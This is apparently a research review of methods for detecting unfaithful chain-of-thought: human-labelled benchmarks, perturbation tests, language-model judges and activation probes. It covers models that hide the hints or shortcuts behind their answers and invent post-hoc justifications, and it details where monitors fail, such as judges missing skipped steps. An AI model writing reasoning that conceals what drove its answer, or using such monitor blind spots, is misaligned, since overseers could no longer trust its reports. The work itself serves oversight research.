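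Levine and Drasgow's ratio seems a better starting point than lz, because it does not depend on which pattern is typical. Researchers could run the four checks on outputs from hint tests and count how often each pattern of passes and failures occurs in traces labelled faithful and in those labelled unfaithful. Four checks have only 16 possible patterns, so researchers could estimate each pattern's frequency directly, without assuming that the checks are independent. The index would be designed for planted hints and might do poorly on other kinds of unfaithfulness, just as an index for leaked questions can miss carelessness.

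It would also need many more faithful examples than some collections provide. Only 127 of the 1,016 BonaFide traces are labeled faithful, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean wrongly flagging about one trace.

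## Detectors that read the text, tested against human labels

Any index built from labelled outputs depends on who the labellers were and what they could see. For FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues had people read each trace and decide whether it was faithful, then tested eleven detection methods against those labels. None examines a model's internal activations, though two use its token probabilities.

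### How people labelled the traces

The questions came from four sets: 100 logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA), 100 factual questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 100 algebra word problems (AQuA), and the biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The answers came from two small models with downloadable weights (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and two closed models (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

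Two experts in language-model reasoning annotated the traces in three rounds. In the first, each worked alone, recording a label, a confidence level and, for unfaithful traces, the reason and the steps responsible. In the second, they discussed the traces they disagreed on or felt unsure about. In the third, they checked each other's labels and discarded any traces they still could not agree on. Their final Cohen's kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the question set. That is very high, but they had already discussed their disagreements and dropped the hardest cases. Two people who labelled the same traces independently would probably agree less.

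Shen and colleagues divide unfaithful traces into two categories. In post-hoc reasoning (42% of them), the model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a spurious reasoning chain (58%), the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. Each category has four visible signs. The most common signs were skipping an essential step, in about a quarter of unfaithful traces, and arguing for the chosen option while neglecting the others, in about a fifth.

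One question asks for the surname of a New Yorker called Bernie who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act. The model correctly picks Goetz, but its trace describes a subway incident in which one person bit another. Bernhard Goetz actually shot four young men on a subway train in 1984. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful because it gave no good reason for choosing between the candidates, and it seems likely that the model recalled the name and invented the rest.

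The label on another example is less convincing. A model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. Its reasoning derives the word from the Greek for deep sleep, and its answer is that "coma" did not stand for anything. The answer is correct and the steps seem to support it. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the trace does not appear to overturn anything.

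### How the detectors work

Five of the methods change the trace or the question and check whether the answer changes too:

- Adding mistakes puts an incorrect step into the trace.
- Removing steps deletes part of it.
- Early answering cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately.
- Paraphrasing rewords important steps, sometimes distorting what they mean.
- Option shuffling puts the multiple-choice options in a different order.

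These methods apply Lanham and colleagues' tests to one trace at a time. They change the trace and flag it as possibly unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Here too, an unchanged answer does not prove that the trace is unfaithful.

Two more methods use the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. Answer tracing measures how much each step raises the probability of the final answer *a*:

Δᵢ = P(*a* | *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ) − P(*a* | *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ₋₁).

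If the trace produced the answer, this probability should generally rise as the trace goes on. If it is already 95% before the first step, the model had probably settled on the answer by then. Information gain compares how predictable the trace is with and without the question. A trace that is just as likely without the question probably has little to do with the question. Shen and colleagues ran both methods only on the two models with downloadable weights.

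The last two detectors are judges, stronger language models prompted to assess a trace. A step judge checks each step for errors. A whole-trace judge, which Shen and colleagues took from Arcuschin and colleagues, decides whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. The remaining two of the eleven methods, random guessing and perplexity, are simple baselines. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to a language model.

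### Scores by family

The table averages Shen and colleagues' F1 scores over the four question sets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Five tests that change the trace or options | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Two probability methods | 0.41 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Step judge | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
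| Whole-trace judge | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The annotators judged about a third of all traces unfaithful, so a detector that flagged every trace would have an F1 of about 0.50 on the whole collection. The tests that change the trace or options do worse than this on average, but individual tests vary a lot. Adding mistakes to the trace reached an F1 of 0.67 on Llama's algebra traces but only 0.15 on GPT-4o-mini's biomedical ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that each step in algebra depends on the one before, so a planted mistake carries through to the answer, while a factual answer often does not depend on the altered step.

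The tests also give conflicting results. Zaman and Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the traces the hint test had labelled unfaithful were faithful according to other measures.

Judges did best, but their advantage shrank on the two closed models. Shen and colleagues say the judges' F1 scores are typically between 0.65 and 0.77, but that range fits the small models much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, on which the whole-trace judge scored between 0.42 and 0.55. They call this a "scalability paradox", in which stronger models write unfaithful traces that are more convincing and so harder to detect.

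F1 tends to fall when fewer traces are unfaithful, and the closed models had fewer of them, which explains some of the drop. Random guessing also scored much lower on those models. On the logic questions, the whole-trace judge's kappa did not fall consistently for the closed models. It was 0.46 for Llama, 0.47 for Qwen, 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.30 for Gemini.

The exact scores also need caution because a few are incompatible with each other. For Llama's algebra traces, the whole-trace judge's accuracy of 82% and F1 of 0.678 allow a kappa of at most 0.57, but the paper reports 0.63. The judge's algebra scores for the other three models have the same problem. The judge could answer "uncertain", and the three measures may have treated those answers differently.

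### What the annotators could see

The annotators read the question, the trace and the answer, but could not see the model's internal workings. They could therefore label only visible signs of unfaithfulness, and they would miss a copied answer if the derivation written for it was flawless.

The opposite mistake, judging a faithful trace unfaithful, is also possible. A skipped step counts as a sign of unfaithfulness, but the model may have skipped that step internally too. The trace would then report the model's reasoning accurately, even though the argument is poor. A reader often can't tell whether the model omitted a step from its reasoning or only from the trace.

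This also makes the judges' good results harder to interpret. The prompt for the whole-trace judge describes post-hoc rationalisation and spurious reasoning in much the same terms as the annotators' categories. The step judge checks for errors instead, and scores lower. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between errors and unfaithfulness, but the whole-trace judge may also score higher simply because it applies the same criteria as the annotators.

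Shen and colleagues accept that the labels are a substitute, but argue that unfaithful reasoning often leaves recognisable signs, which are a practical place to start. They planned to check later whether the signs match what happens inside a model.

Several of the same researchers have since made a first attempt in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which compares written traces with an approximate reconstruction of Llama 3.1 8B's internal computation. Post-hoc traces differed from the reconstruction mainly in the content of individual steps (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.22 for the links between steps), while spurious chains differed mainly in the links (0.61, against 0.24 for content). The detector had been trained on the same human labels to give unfaithful traces larger mismatches, so some correlation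 was guaranteed. But its training objective did not distinguish post-hoc traces from spurious chains, so the contrast between them is some evidence that the annotators were noticing a real difference, though it does not show how many fluent but invented traces they missed.

### Right answers and wrong answers

Unfaithful labels are much more common on wrong answers, so a detector with a good overall score may mostly be detecting mistakes. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested this on the released FaithCoT-Bench data in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. Their counts differ considerably from those in the original paper.

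| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, released data | 682 | 107 | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers, released data | 281 | 233 | 45.3% |
| Right answers, original paper | 605 | 185 | 23.4% |
| Wrong answers, original paper | 189 | 204 | 51.9% |

In the released data, 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) have wrong answers, compared with 204 of 389 (52%) in the original paper. The release contains more traces, but that cannot fully explain the difference, because the number of unfaithful traces with right answers fell from 185 to 107. Angdembay and colleagues could not recover the earlier labels, so they treat the 69% as a property of this release.

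Angdembay and colleagues also found that the release's documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Anyone who relied on it would have treated right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. They worked out the correct meanings by comparing the codes with the stored answers, and the maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

The data still contain some noise. Each trace has a separate yes-or-no label for unfaithfulness, which contradicts the code in 56 of 1,303 cases. By that label, 15% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones have unfaithful traces. The wrong answers include 105 outputs for which the release stored no readable final answer.

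A detector with access to the correct answers could flag every trace with a wrong answer without reading the trace. In the released data, it would flag 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) and 281 of the 963 faithful ones (29%). For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC is the average of the true positive rate and the share of faithful traces left unflagged, so this detector would score (0.69 + 0.71)/2, or 0.70. An operator couldn't use it without already knowing the correct answers, but it is a baseline that a method for detecting unfaithfulness ought to beat.

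Angdembay and colleagues compared several methods with this standard:

- The step-removal score measures how much the answer's probability changes when a step is missing.
- Prefix instability measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift from one step to the next.
- The support count uses a smaller language model to count steps that do not follow from the question and the earlier steps.
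- The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which rated each trace from 0 to 100 for unfaithfulness without seeing the right answer. Angdembay and colleagues wrote one prompt in advance and never adjusted it.

| Method | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every wrong answer | 0.696 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
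| Support count | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The figures are AUROCs. The first five rows cover 633 traces from Llama and Qwen, and the judge's row covers all 1,303. "Reversed" means the method worked only when a score meant to indicate faithfulness counted as a sign of unfaithfulness.

Apart from the judge, no method identified unfaithful traces better than checking whether the answer was wrong, although step removal's shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. On wrong answers, where most unfaithful traces are, none of them did detectably better than guessing, but this group had only 270 traces, so a modest effect could have been missed. The support count's result on right answers seems to come mostly from length, because longer traces contain more unsupported steps. The share of steps that were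 unsupported did no better than chance.

The judge was clearly better than these methods, and its score of 0.679 on wrong answers can't come from spotting mistakes, since every answer in that group was wrong. But that score is an average over very different kinds of question. On wrong answers, the judge scored 0.88 in algebra, close to its 0.91 on right ones, but only 0.60 to 0.64 on the other three question sets. A reader can check algebra line by line, which may make it easier to distinguish an honest slip from steps that were never going to lead to the answer. When a model gets a fact wrong, an honest false belief and an invented justification can look the same.

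This breakdown also gives little support to the scalability paradox. Among wrong answers, the judge did slightly better on traces from GPT-4o-mini (0.66) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.64) than on traces from Llama (0.60). GPT-4o-mini judged some of its own traces, but excluding them hardly changed the overall results.

The judge's overall score of 0.782 partly reflects the mix of right and wrong answers. Wrong answers more often have unfaithful traces, and the judge's ratings also predict whether an answer is wrong, with an AUROC of 0.684. On questions that a model nearly always got right, the judge's score would depend almost entirely on how well it separated faithful from unfaithful traces among the right answers.

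The annotators may also have known which answers were wrong and read those traces more suspiciously. Angdembay and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the 69%. They point out that the gap between right and wrong answers is the same with the yes-or-no label, but this is not very reassuring if the same annotators assigned both labels. The judge's results are more reassuring, because the judge never saw the right answers and could still separate faithful from unfaithful traces within each group.

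### Why the step-removal score runs backwards

Step removal is supposed to measure whether a trace matters to the answer. For a trace with *T* steps, the score that Angdembay and colleagues examined is

*S* = (1/*T*) Σ |P(*a* | whole trace) − P(*a* | trace without step *i*)|.

A high score means the answer depends on the steps, which should indicate faithfulness. Used this way, the score had an AUROC of 0.349 against the human labels, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

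Angdembay and colleagues think this happens because a model that can solve a problem doesn't need every step written out. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.96 after a three-step trace, and 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94 when each step is removed in turn. The average change is only 0.03, so the trace looks unfaithful, although the model may have worked out the missing step itself. Suppose another model can't solve the problem and has written three steps to justify an answer it reached some other way. Its probability might fall from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55. The average change is 0.35, so this trace looks far more faithful.

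The average scores in the data fit this account. Among right answers, faithful traces averaged 0.23, the lowest of the four groups, and unfaithful traces averaged 0.41, the highest. Among wrong answers, faithful traces averaged 0.37 and unfaithful ones 0.40. The reversal is strongest on right answers (AUROC 0.333) and nearly absent on wrong ones (AUROC 0.470).

Angdembay and colleagues also tested the score without human labels. They took problems that a model had got wrong, asked them again with a hint giving the right answer, and kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with traces from problems the model had solved unaided. On multiple-choice algebra, the score's AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen, so it again ranked the traces in the wrong order more often than not. This supports the explanation but is weaker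 evidence about faithfulness, because the comparison traces came from problems the model could solve unaided. The labels are also noisy, since Llama solved 59% of the problems it had supposedly needed the hint for on a fresh attempt without it.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) had already found a similar link when comparing whole models. Scores based on whether a model's answer changes without the trace largely track that model's accuracy.

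Reversing the score would improve its AUROC on this collection, but the reversed score would flag a trace because the answer depended on it. On hard problems, where a model needs to work through every step, it would tend to flag faithful reasoning. A person-fit index that included step removal would have the same problem, so its builders would need labelled outputs at each level of difficulty.

### Whether judges can find a planted error

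When a judge disagrees with human annotators, their labels can't show whether the judge or the annotators missed a flaw. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) avoided this problem by inserting the flaws themselves. They took 450 competition mathematics solutions in which human labellers had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the step before, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The other steps stayed the same.

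The experiment tests whether judges notice breaks in an argument, one of the things FaithCoT-Bench's annotators looked for, though a planted error is not in itself unfaithful reasoning.

In one task, the judges saw a step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the other, they read the whole solution and named the first faulty step, if there was one.

| Judge | One step: altered flagged | One step: correct flagged | Whole solution: altered flagged | Whole solution: flawless flagged | Right step named |
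|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% | 68% |

On whole solutions, the three judges flagged 88% to 94% of the altered ones, but also 40% to 55% of the flawless ones. Averaging the share of altered solutions flagged and the share of flawless ones not flagged, as for the detector that flags wrong answers, gives AUROCs of 0.67, 0.70 and 0.77, in the order of the table. On single steps, the same judges reached 0.86, 0.83 and 0.91.

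The judges often flagged an altered solution for the wrong reason. o4-mini flagged 94% of the altered solutions but named the altered step in only 68%. Judges that named the wrong step tended to choose an earlier one, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

This suggests checking a trace one step at a time, but false alarms would then accumulate. The solutions had a median of 13 steps. If a judge had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, it would flag at least one step in about 75% of flawless 13-step solutions. Mittal and Arike suggest that combining judges could raise detection above 98%, because different judges tend to miss different errors. But flagging a step whenever any judge flags it would also combine their false alarms.

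Judges were worse at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. Mittal and Arike had no human ratings, so their reference was GPT-4.1, which could see which steps were gone and gave an average of 2.2. At 70% deletion, the judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the reference (rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.33). This weakness matters because skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness in FaithCoT-Bench.

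Each judge had only one prompt per task, and Mittal and Arike warn that better prompts might remove some of these failures. All the problems were mathematical, and the judges missed more errors in steps written mostly in words than in steps full of symbols, so they might do worse on ordinary prose.

### Older models and older judges

Three of the four models in FaithCoT-Bench date from 2024, and two have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models wrote short traces because they were prompted to reason step by step, while many current models learn in training to write much longer ones. The share of unfaithful traces in the benchmark is therefore a poor guide to current models. In the forum post *inference time compute more faithful a research note*, two early models trained to reason at length were significantly more likely than ordinary models to acknowledge the cues that had changed their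 answers.

The annotators' criteria may not transfer well to long traces either. FaithCoT-Bench counts an unexplained reversal as a sign of unfaithfulness, but long traces often contain false starts and abrupt reversals that may accurately record how the model reached its answer.

The problem with step removal is more likely to carry over, because it arises when the model works out the missing step itself, and a more capable model should be able to do this on more questions. We therefore expect the score to become less useful as models improve, though nobody appears to have tested this on current models with human labels.

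The judges are also old, and a judge's ability seems to matter. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* tested judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters against the FaithCoT-Bench labels. Their balanced accuracy, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the same as AUROC, ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 across the question sets. GPT-4o-mini's 0.782 comes from graded scores on all the sets together, so it is not directly comparable, but the difference suggests a current frontier model might do better still.

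Answer tracing did better in that paper than in Shen and colleagues' tests. Its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.74 when Qwen3-4B read traces from other models. The paper does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so some of this performance may again come from detecting mistakes.

Even a much better judge would have access only to the text. Angdembay and colleagues found that, on Llama's wrong answers, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations detected differences that the judge missed.

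## Detectors that read the model's internal activations

A model that leaves a hint out of its trace has still processed the hint, and that processing affects its activations. An activation is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that a layer of the network produces for each token. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can record its activations, so a detector can use them alongside the text or instead of it.

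### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as its input. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect outputs with known labels, for instance from a hint test.
2. Record the activation at one layer and one token of each output, such as the last token before the answer.
3. Fit a formula that turns an activation into a score, so that outputs labelled bad tend to score higher.
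4. Check the scores on outputs from new questions.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and fitting the probe gave weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. An output with the activation (1.0, 0.3) would score 2 × 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, which the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)) turns into a probability of 0.77. An output with the activation (0.2, 0.6) would score −0.7, or a probability of 0.33.

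Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, mainly used a probe that can also fit curved patterns. It compares a new activation *x* with each labelled example *x*′ by calculating their similarity,

exp(−√((*x* − *x*′)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *x*′))/*L*),

where *M* sets how much each direction counts and *L* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. After each fit, the method increases the weight in *M* of the directions that change the score most, and then fits again, for ten rounds. This usually beat a linear probe, although the linear probe did better on Llama 3.1 8B once the reasoning was complete.

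A probe can also find information that the model did not use, so finding a hint in the activations doesn't prove that the hint produced the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a probe to identify the hinted option from the last token of traces that never mentioned the hint. For Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, it was right more than 86% of the time in every setting, and it remained accurate when the model had rejected the hint. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy fell from 99% at the start of the trace to near the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

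### Detecting hints that changed the answer

Their main experiment used those three models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, on general knowledge, school science, common sense and algebra. Each model answered every question without a hint, and then again with hints towards each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer placed in the model's own earlier turn, or a tag in the metadata. Mirtaheri and Belkin then sorted the hinted outputs into three groups:

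- **Motivated:** the model switched to the hinted option.
- **Aligned:** the model gave the hinted option both with and without the hint.
- **Resistant:** the model kept its original answer, which was not the hinted one.

Anyone who knows the hint can spot a resistant output from its answer, so the main test was to distinguish motivated outputs from aligned ones. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They did not apply this filter when the hint was in the model's earlier turn, so some of those traces may openly refer to the earlier answer.

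The probes were compared with a monitor based on GPT-5-nano, which received the prompt, the trace, the answer and a description of the hint, and rated from 0 to 1 the likelihood that the hint had changed the answer. Probes that used the activation just before the reasoning began had AUROCs similar to the monitor's. Probes that used the activation at the end of the reasoning beat the monitor on all three models, but by less on Llama. In a harder test, the early probes had to distinguish motivated outputs from both other groups before the model had written anything. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, question set and hint.

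An early probe could save money by letting an operator stop a suspicious run before paying for the reasoning. But it can't assess a trace the model hasn't written yet. It predicts that a hint will change the answer, and the model might still acknowledge the hint in its reasoning.

The comparison also gives the probes an advantage. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each combination of model, question set and hint type, using outputs from up to 3,200 questions. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model and had one prompt with no examples. A stronger monitor, or one given examples, might do better.

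### What the flip labels leave open

The labels come from comparing two runs with sampling randomness set to zero, so repeating the test should give the same label. But as Bürger and colleagues explained, the hint may only have changed which of two nearly tied answers the model gave.

The aligned group is a bigger problem for measuring faithfulness, because it can include outputs that used the hint without needing it. If such a trace leaves out the hint, it is just as unfaithful as a motivated one, but it counts as a negative. The probe therefore learns to detect whether the hint changed the answer, and it learns to treat some unfaithful traces as negatives.

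A detector could also succeed by detecting wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint, and follows hints towards each of the other options equally often. Aligned outputs repeat the model's original answer, so 20% of them are wrong. Motivated outputs switch to the hinted answer, so they are wrong whenever the original answer was right and two-thirds of the time when it was wrong, or 93% overall. A detector that flagged every wrong answer would have an AUROC of (0.93 + 0.80)/2, or 0.87, without any information about the hint's influence. Real models probably follow correct hints more readily, which would make this method less effective. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently, and leave the question to later work.

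Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues encountered this shortcut in 2026 while building a public set of tasks for testing detectors. When their hints could point to wrong answers, monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model had answered correctly. The researchers switched to hints that always pointed to the correct answer, which made the task much harder.

### Comparing the trace with the model's circuits

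A probe gives a score without showing how the model reached its answer. CIE-Scorer is the detector from May 2026 with which Shen and colleagues compared written traces with Llama 3.1 8B's internal computation. It has five steps:

1. **Select tokens.** In each sentence, discard the tokens that the model was most certain about. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model finish the sentence again, and measure how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. Keep the few tokens that matter most, giving some extra weight to those the model was unsure about.
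2. **Trace circuits.** Replace part of each layer with a trained substitute that breaks activations into simpler units called features. Calculate how much each feature at the selected tokens contributes to later features and to the next token. Each contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection.
3. **Build an internal graph.** Use a neural network to compress each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers. Each sentence becomes a point in the graph, with links to the next sentence and to later sentences whose numbers are similar.
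4. **Build an external graph.** Do the same with the average of the model's ordinary activations over each sentence.
5. **Measure the distance.** Match the two graphs as closely as possible, and flag the trace if the remaining difference exceeds a cut-off.

The distance is

min Σ [α(*A*ᵢⱼ − *B*ₖₗ)² + (1 − α)‖*x*ᵢ − *y*ₖ‖²] πᵢₖπⱼₗ,

where the minimum is over all ways π of matching the sentences in one graph to those in the other. *A* and *B* are the strengths of the links in the two graphs, and *x* and *y* are the numbers that represent the sentences. The first term measures differences in how sentences connect, and the second measures differences in content. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.4 or 0.5, so both count about equally.

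The external graph also comes from the model's activations, so the method compares two measurements of the same network and does not test either against an outside reader's understanding of the text. Because its training relies on the human labels, CIE-Scorer is closer to a classifier of those labels than to an independent measure of faithfulness. Shen and colleagues tested versions with various parts removed, but none that replaced the circuits with an ordinary probe trained on the same labels, so it is unclear whether the circuits justify the computation they require.

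An earlier circuit-based method ran out of memory on two of the four question sets when run on an 80-gigabyte graphics card. CIE-Scorer traces 62% to 69% fewer tokens and ran on all four sets, but it still needs the model's weights and a set of substitutes trained for that model.

On Llama 3.1 8B's traces from FaithCoT-Bench, CIE-Scorer had the highest accuracy in the paper's comparison table, between 69% and 78%. But that table leaves out the whole-trace judge, which did best when Shen and colleagues compared detectors in FaithCoT-Bench.

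| Question set | CIE-Scorer accuracy | CIE-Scorer F1 | Whole-trace judge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69% | 0.608 | 0.777 |
| Common misconceptions | 78% | 0.715 | 0.697 |
| Algebra | 77% | 0.728 | 0.678 |
| Biomedicine | 78% | 0.797 | 0.792 |

CIE-Scorer is slightly ahead of the judge on three question sets but far behind on logic. The judge has a higher average F1, 0.736 against 0.712, and needed no access to the model and no training on these labels.

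These scores may not come from the same traces. The only judge in the CIE-Scorer table has the same F1 scores as FaithCoT-Bench's step judge on all four question sets, though it is listed under a different name. This suggests that Shen and colleagues reused the earlier results, which cover all the labelled traces. CIE-Scorer needed some of those traces for training and for choosing its cut-off, so it was presumably tested on the rest. The paper does not give the sizes of these groups. Each question set had at most 100 questions. If 30 traces were left for testing, an accuracy of 77% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

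One figure carried over from FaithCoT-Bench also changed. The test that adds a mistake to the trace has an accuracy of 81.6% on algebra in FaithCoT-Bench, but 71.6% in the newer table. If the original figure is right, this simple test was more accurate on algebra than CIE-Scorer.

CIE-Scorer transferred unevenly between subjects. A detector trained on biomedical questions did slightly better on logic questions than one trained on logic, though this may be due more to small samples than to the method. When either the training or the test questions were algebra, F1 was mostly less than half that of a detector trained on the test subject.

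### Signals that differ between models

Angdembay and colleagues trained linear probes on the same human labels, with separate probes for right and wrong answers so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting wrong answers. They ran each stored trace through the model that had generated it and recorded the activation at the final token.

| Answers | Model | Traces | AUROC at best layer | *p* |
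|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Llama 3.1 8B | 144 | 0.709 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Wrong | Qwen2.5 7B | 126 | 0.616 | 0.32 |
| Right | Llama 3.1 8B | 163 | 0.759 | 0.19 |
| Right | Qwen2.5 7B | 200 | 0.701 | 0.014 |

The *p*-values account for choosing the best layer. At the usual 0.05 threshold, probes detected a signal in Llama's wrong answers and Qwen's right answers. Llama's score on right answers is the highest in the table, but that group contains only 26 unfaithful traces, so chance could explain it. Sample size may therefore explain part of the apparent difference between the models.

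Probes trained on wrong answers did not detectably beat chance on right answers in either model, nor did probes trained on right answers and tested on wrong ones. The average AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.57. An operator might therefore need a separate probe for each group, but could not tell which one to use without knowing whether the answer is right.

The best evidence that activations can add information beyond the text comes from Llama's wrong answers. On these, the GPT-4o-mini judge had an AUROC of 0.60 and the probe had 0.66. Their scores were almost uncorrelated, and averaging them raised the AUROC to 0.70. The gain over the judge alone was statistically significant, but a second way of combining the scores reached only 0.67. Even 0.70 is low for flagging single outputs. If the scores for faithful and unfaithful traces followed normal distributions with equal spread, a cut-off that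 flagged 10% of faithful traces would catch only about 30% of unfaithful ones.

### Training on artificial examples

Human labels are expensive, and the two models in the table have only 221 unfaithful traces in total. Angdembay and colleagues tested whether artificial examples could replace human-labeled ones.

In one method, a model was given the correct answer to a mathematics problem and told to write convincing reasoning for it. Probes were then trained to distinguish these traces from ones where the model had solved the problem itself. The probes detected a difference in all seven models tested, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81. But on the human-labelled traces, Llama's probes averaged 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.56 for right ones, and Qwen's averaged 0.52 for right ones. None of these averages was detectably better than chance. A model told to justify an answer may be doing a different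 task from one that rationalises unprompted.

The other method trained probes on cases where a hint flipped a wrong answer to a right one, as in the test of the step-removal score. Llama probes trained on flips from mathematics problems averaged 0.62 on human-labelled wrong answers (*p* = 0.017) and 0.56 on right answers, though the second result could be chance. Qwen probes trained on mathematics flips did not transfer to wrong answers. Qwen probes trained on logic flips transferred weakly, averaging 0.55 in an exploratory test, while Llama probes trained on logic flips did not transfer.

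Question difficulty probably does not explain Llama's result, although the flips came from harder problems than the comparison traces. A probe given only the question could partly distinguish flips from comparison traces, but it scored 0.41 on the human labels. Oddly, flips, which end in right answers, helped identify unfaithful traces that end in wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that in both cases the written reasoning did not produce the answer the model would have reached by itself.

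The transfer results are a good reason to distrust a probe tested only on the kind of artificial data used to train it. But a probe that detects well-hidden rationalisation could also fail the transfer test, because the human labels record only visible signs of unfaithfulness.

### When the task changes

Ivanova and colleagues built nine tasks to test whether detectors still work when the questions change. None directly measures whether a trace is faithful. The tasks include predicting whether a model is about to stop reasoning, whether a user's opinion swayed it, and whether its answer is unusual for that question. Most labels come from running the same prompt many times.

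They compared three kinds of probe with TF-IDF, which scores a trace by its words and gives more weight to rare ones, and with monitors based on GPT-5.2. On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word-based method beat the best monitor. They scored yes-or-no tasks by multiplying the true positive rate by the share of negatives left unflagged, so guessing yes at random half the time gets 0.25.

The widest gap was on predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues generated 50 continuations of each partial trace. They labelled a trace positive if at least 45 continuations ended after 20 to 60 tokens and negative if at least 45 went past 200, and they discarded all other traces. Every probe trained on other subjects had an AUROC above 0.90 on mathematics puzzles.

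When their examples or cut-offs came from another subject, the monitors flagged 93% to 100% of the partial traces, although only half of the traces were positive. A monitor that flagged 93% could have left at most 14% of the negatives unflagged, which limits its score to 0.14. With examples or cut-offs from mathematics, the monitors that gave graded scores still flagged 67% to 76% of the traces.

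The test was deliberately hard for anyone reading the text. Every partial trace stopped just before the model stated an answer, so all looked nearly finished, but Qwen3-32B often rechecks an answer many times before it stops. The activations evidently contained information about which traces would continue. But the test had only 58 cases. The probes had also trained on 46,160 examples, while the monitors had a handful or none. Ivanova and colleagues chose tasks on which monitors did poorly, so six wins out of nine does not mean probes are usually better.

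Two tasks are closer to unfaithful reasoning. In one, the user gives an opinion on a moral dilemma, and the detector must decide whether the model agreed because of that opinion. The label for a single output depends partly on rates for the whole question. An output counts as swayed if it matches the user's opinion, the opinion raised agreement by more than 30 percentage points, and the model gave that answer less than 15% of the time without the opinion. If agreement rose from just under 15% to 45%, as many as a third of the outputs labelled swayed might have contained the same answer anyway.

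On moral dilemmas, linear probes scored 0.81 and the best monitor 0.83. Both fell to about chance when applied to a new task, detecting whether a user's opinion had swayed the model's verdict on a sarcastic comment. The word-based method transferred best. A baseline that measured only the model's uncertainty during its reasoning had an AUROC of 0.83 on the new task. A detector that seems to pick up deference to the user may therefore be detecting uncertainty, which makes a model easier to sway but is not itself unfaithful.

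In the other task, the hint came from a Stanford professor. On familiar questions, the monitors reached 0.77, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for the probes. On new questions about everyday physical tasks, the monitor without examples fell to 0.46, while the probe that uses activations from the whole trace reached 0.67. The new set had only 20 questions, so this reversal needs to be replicated.

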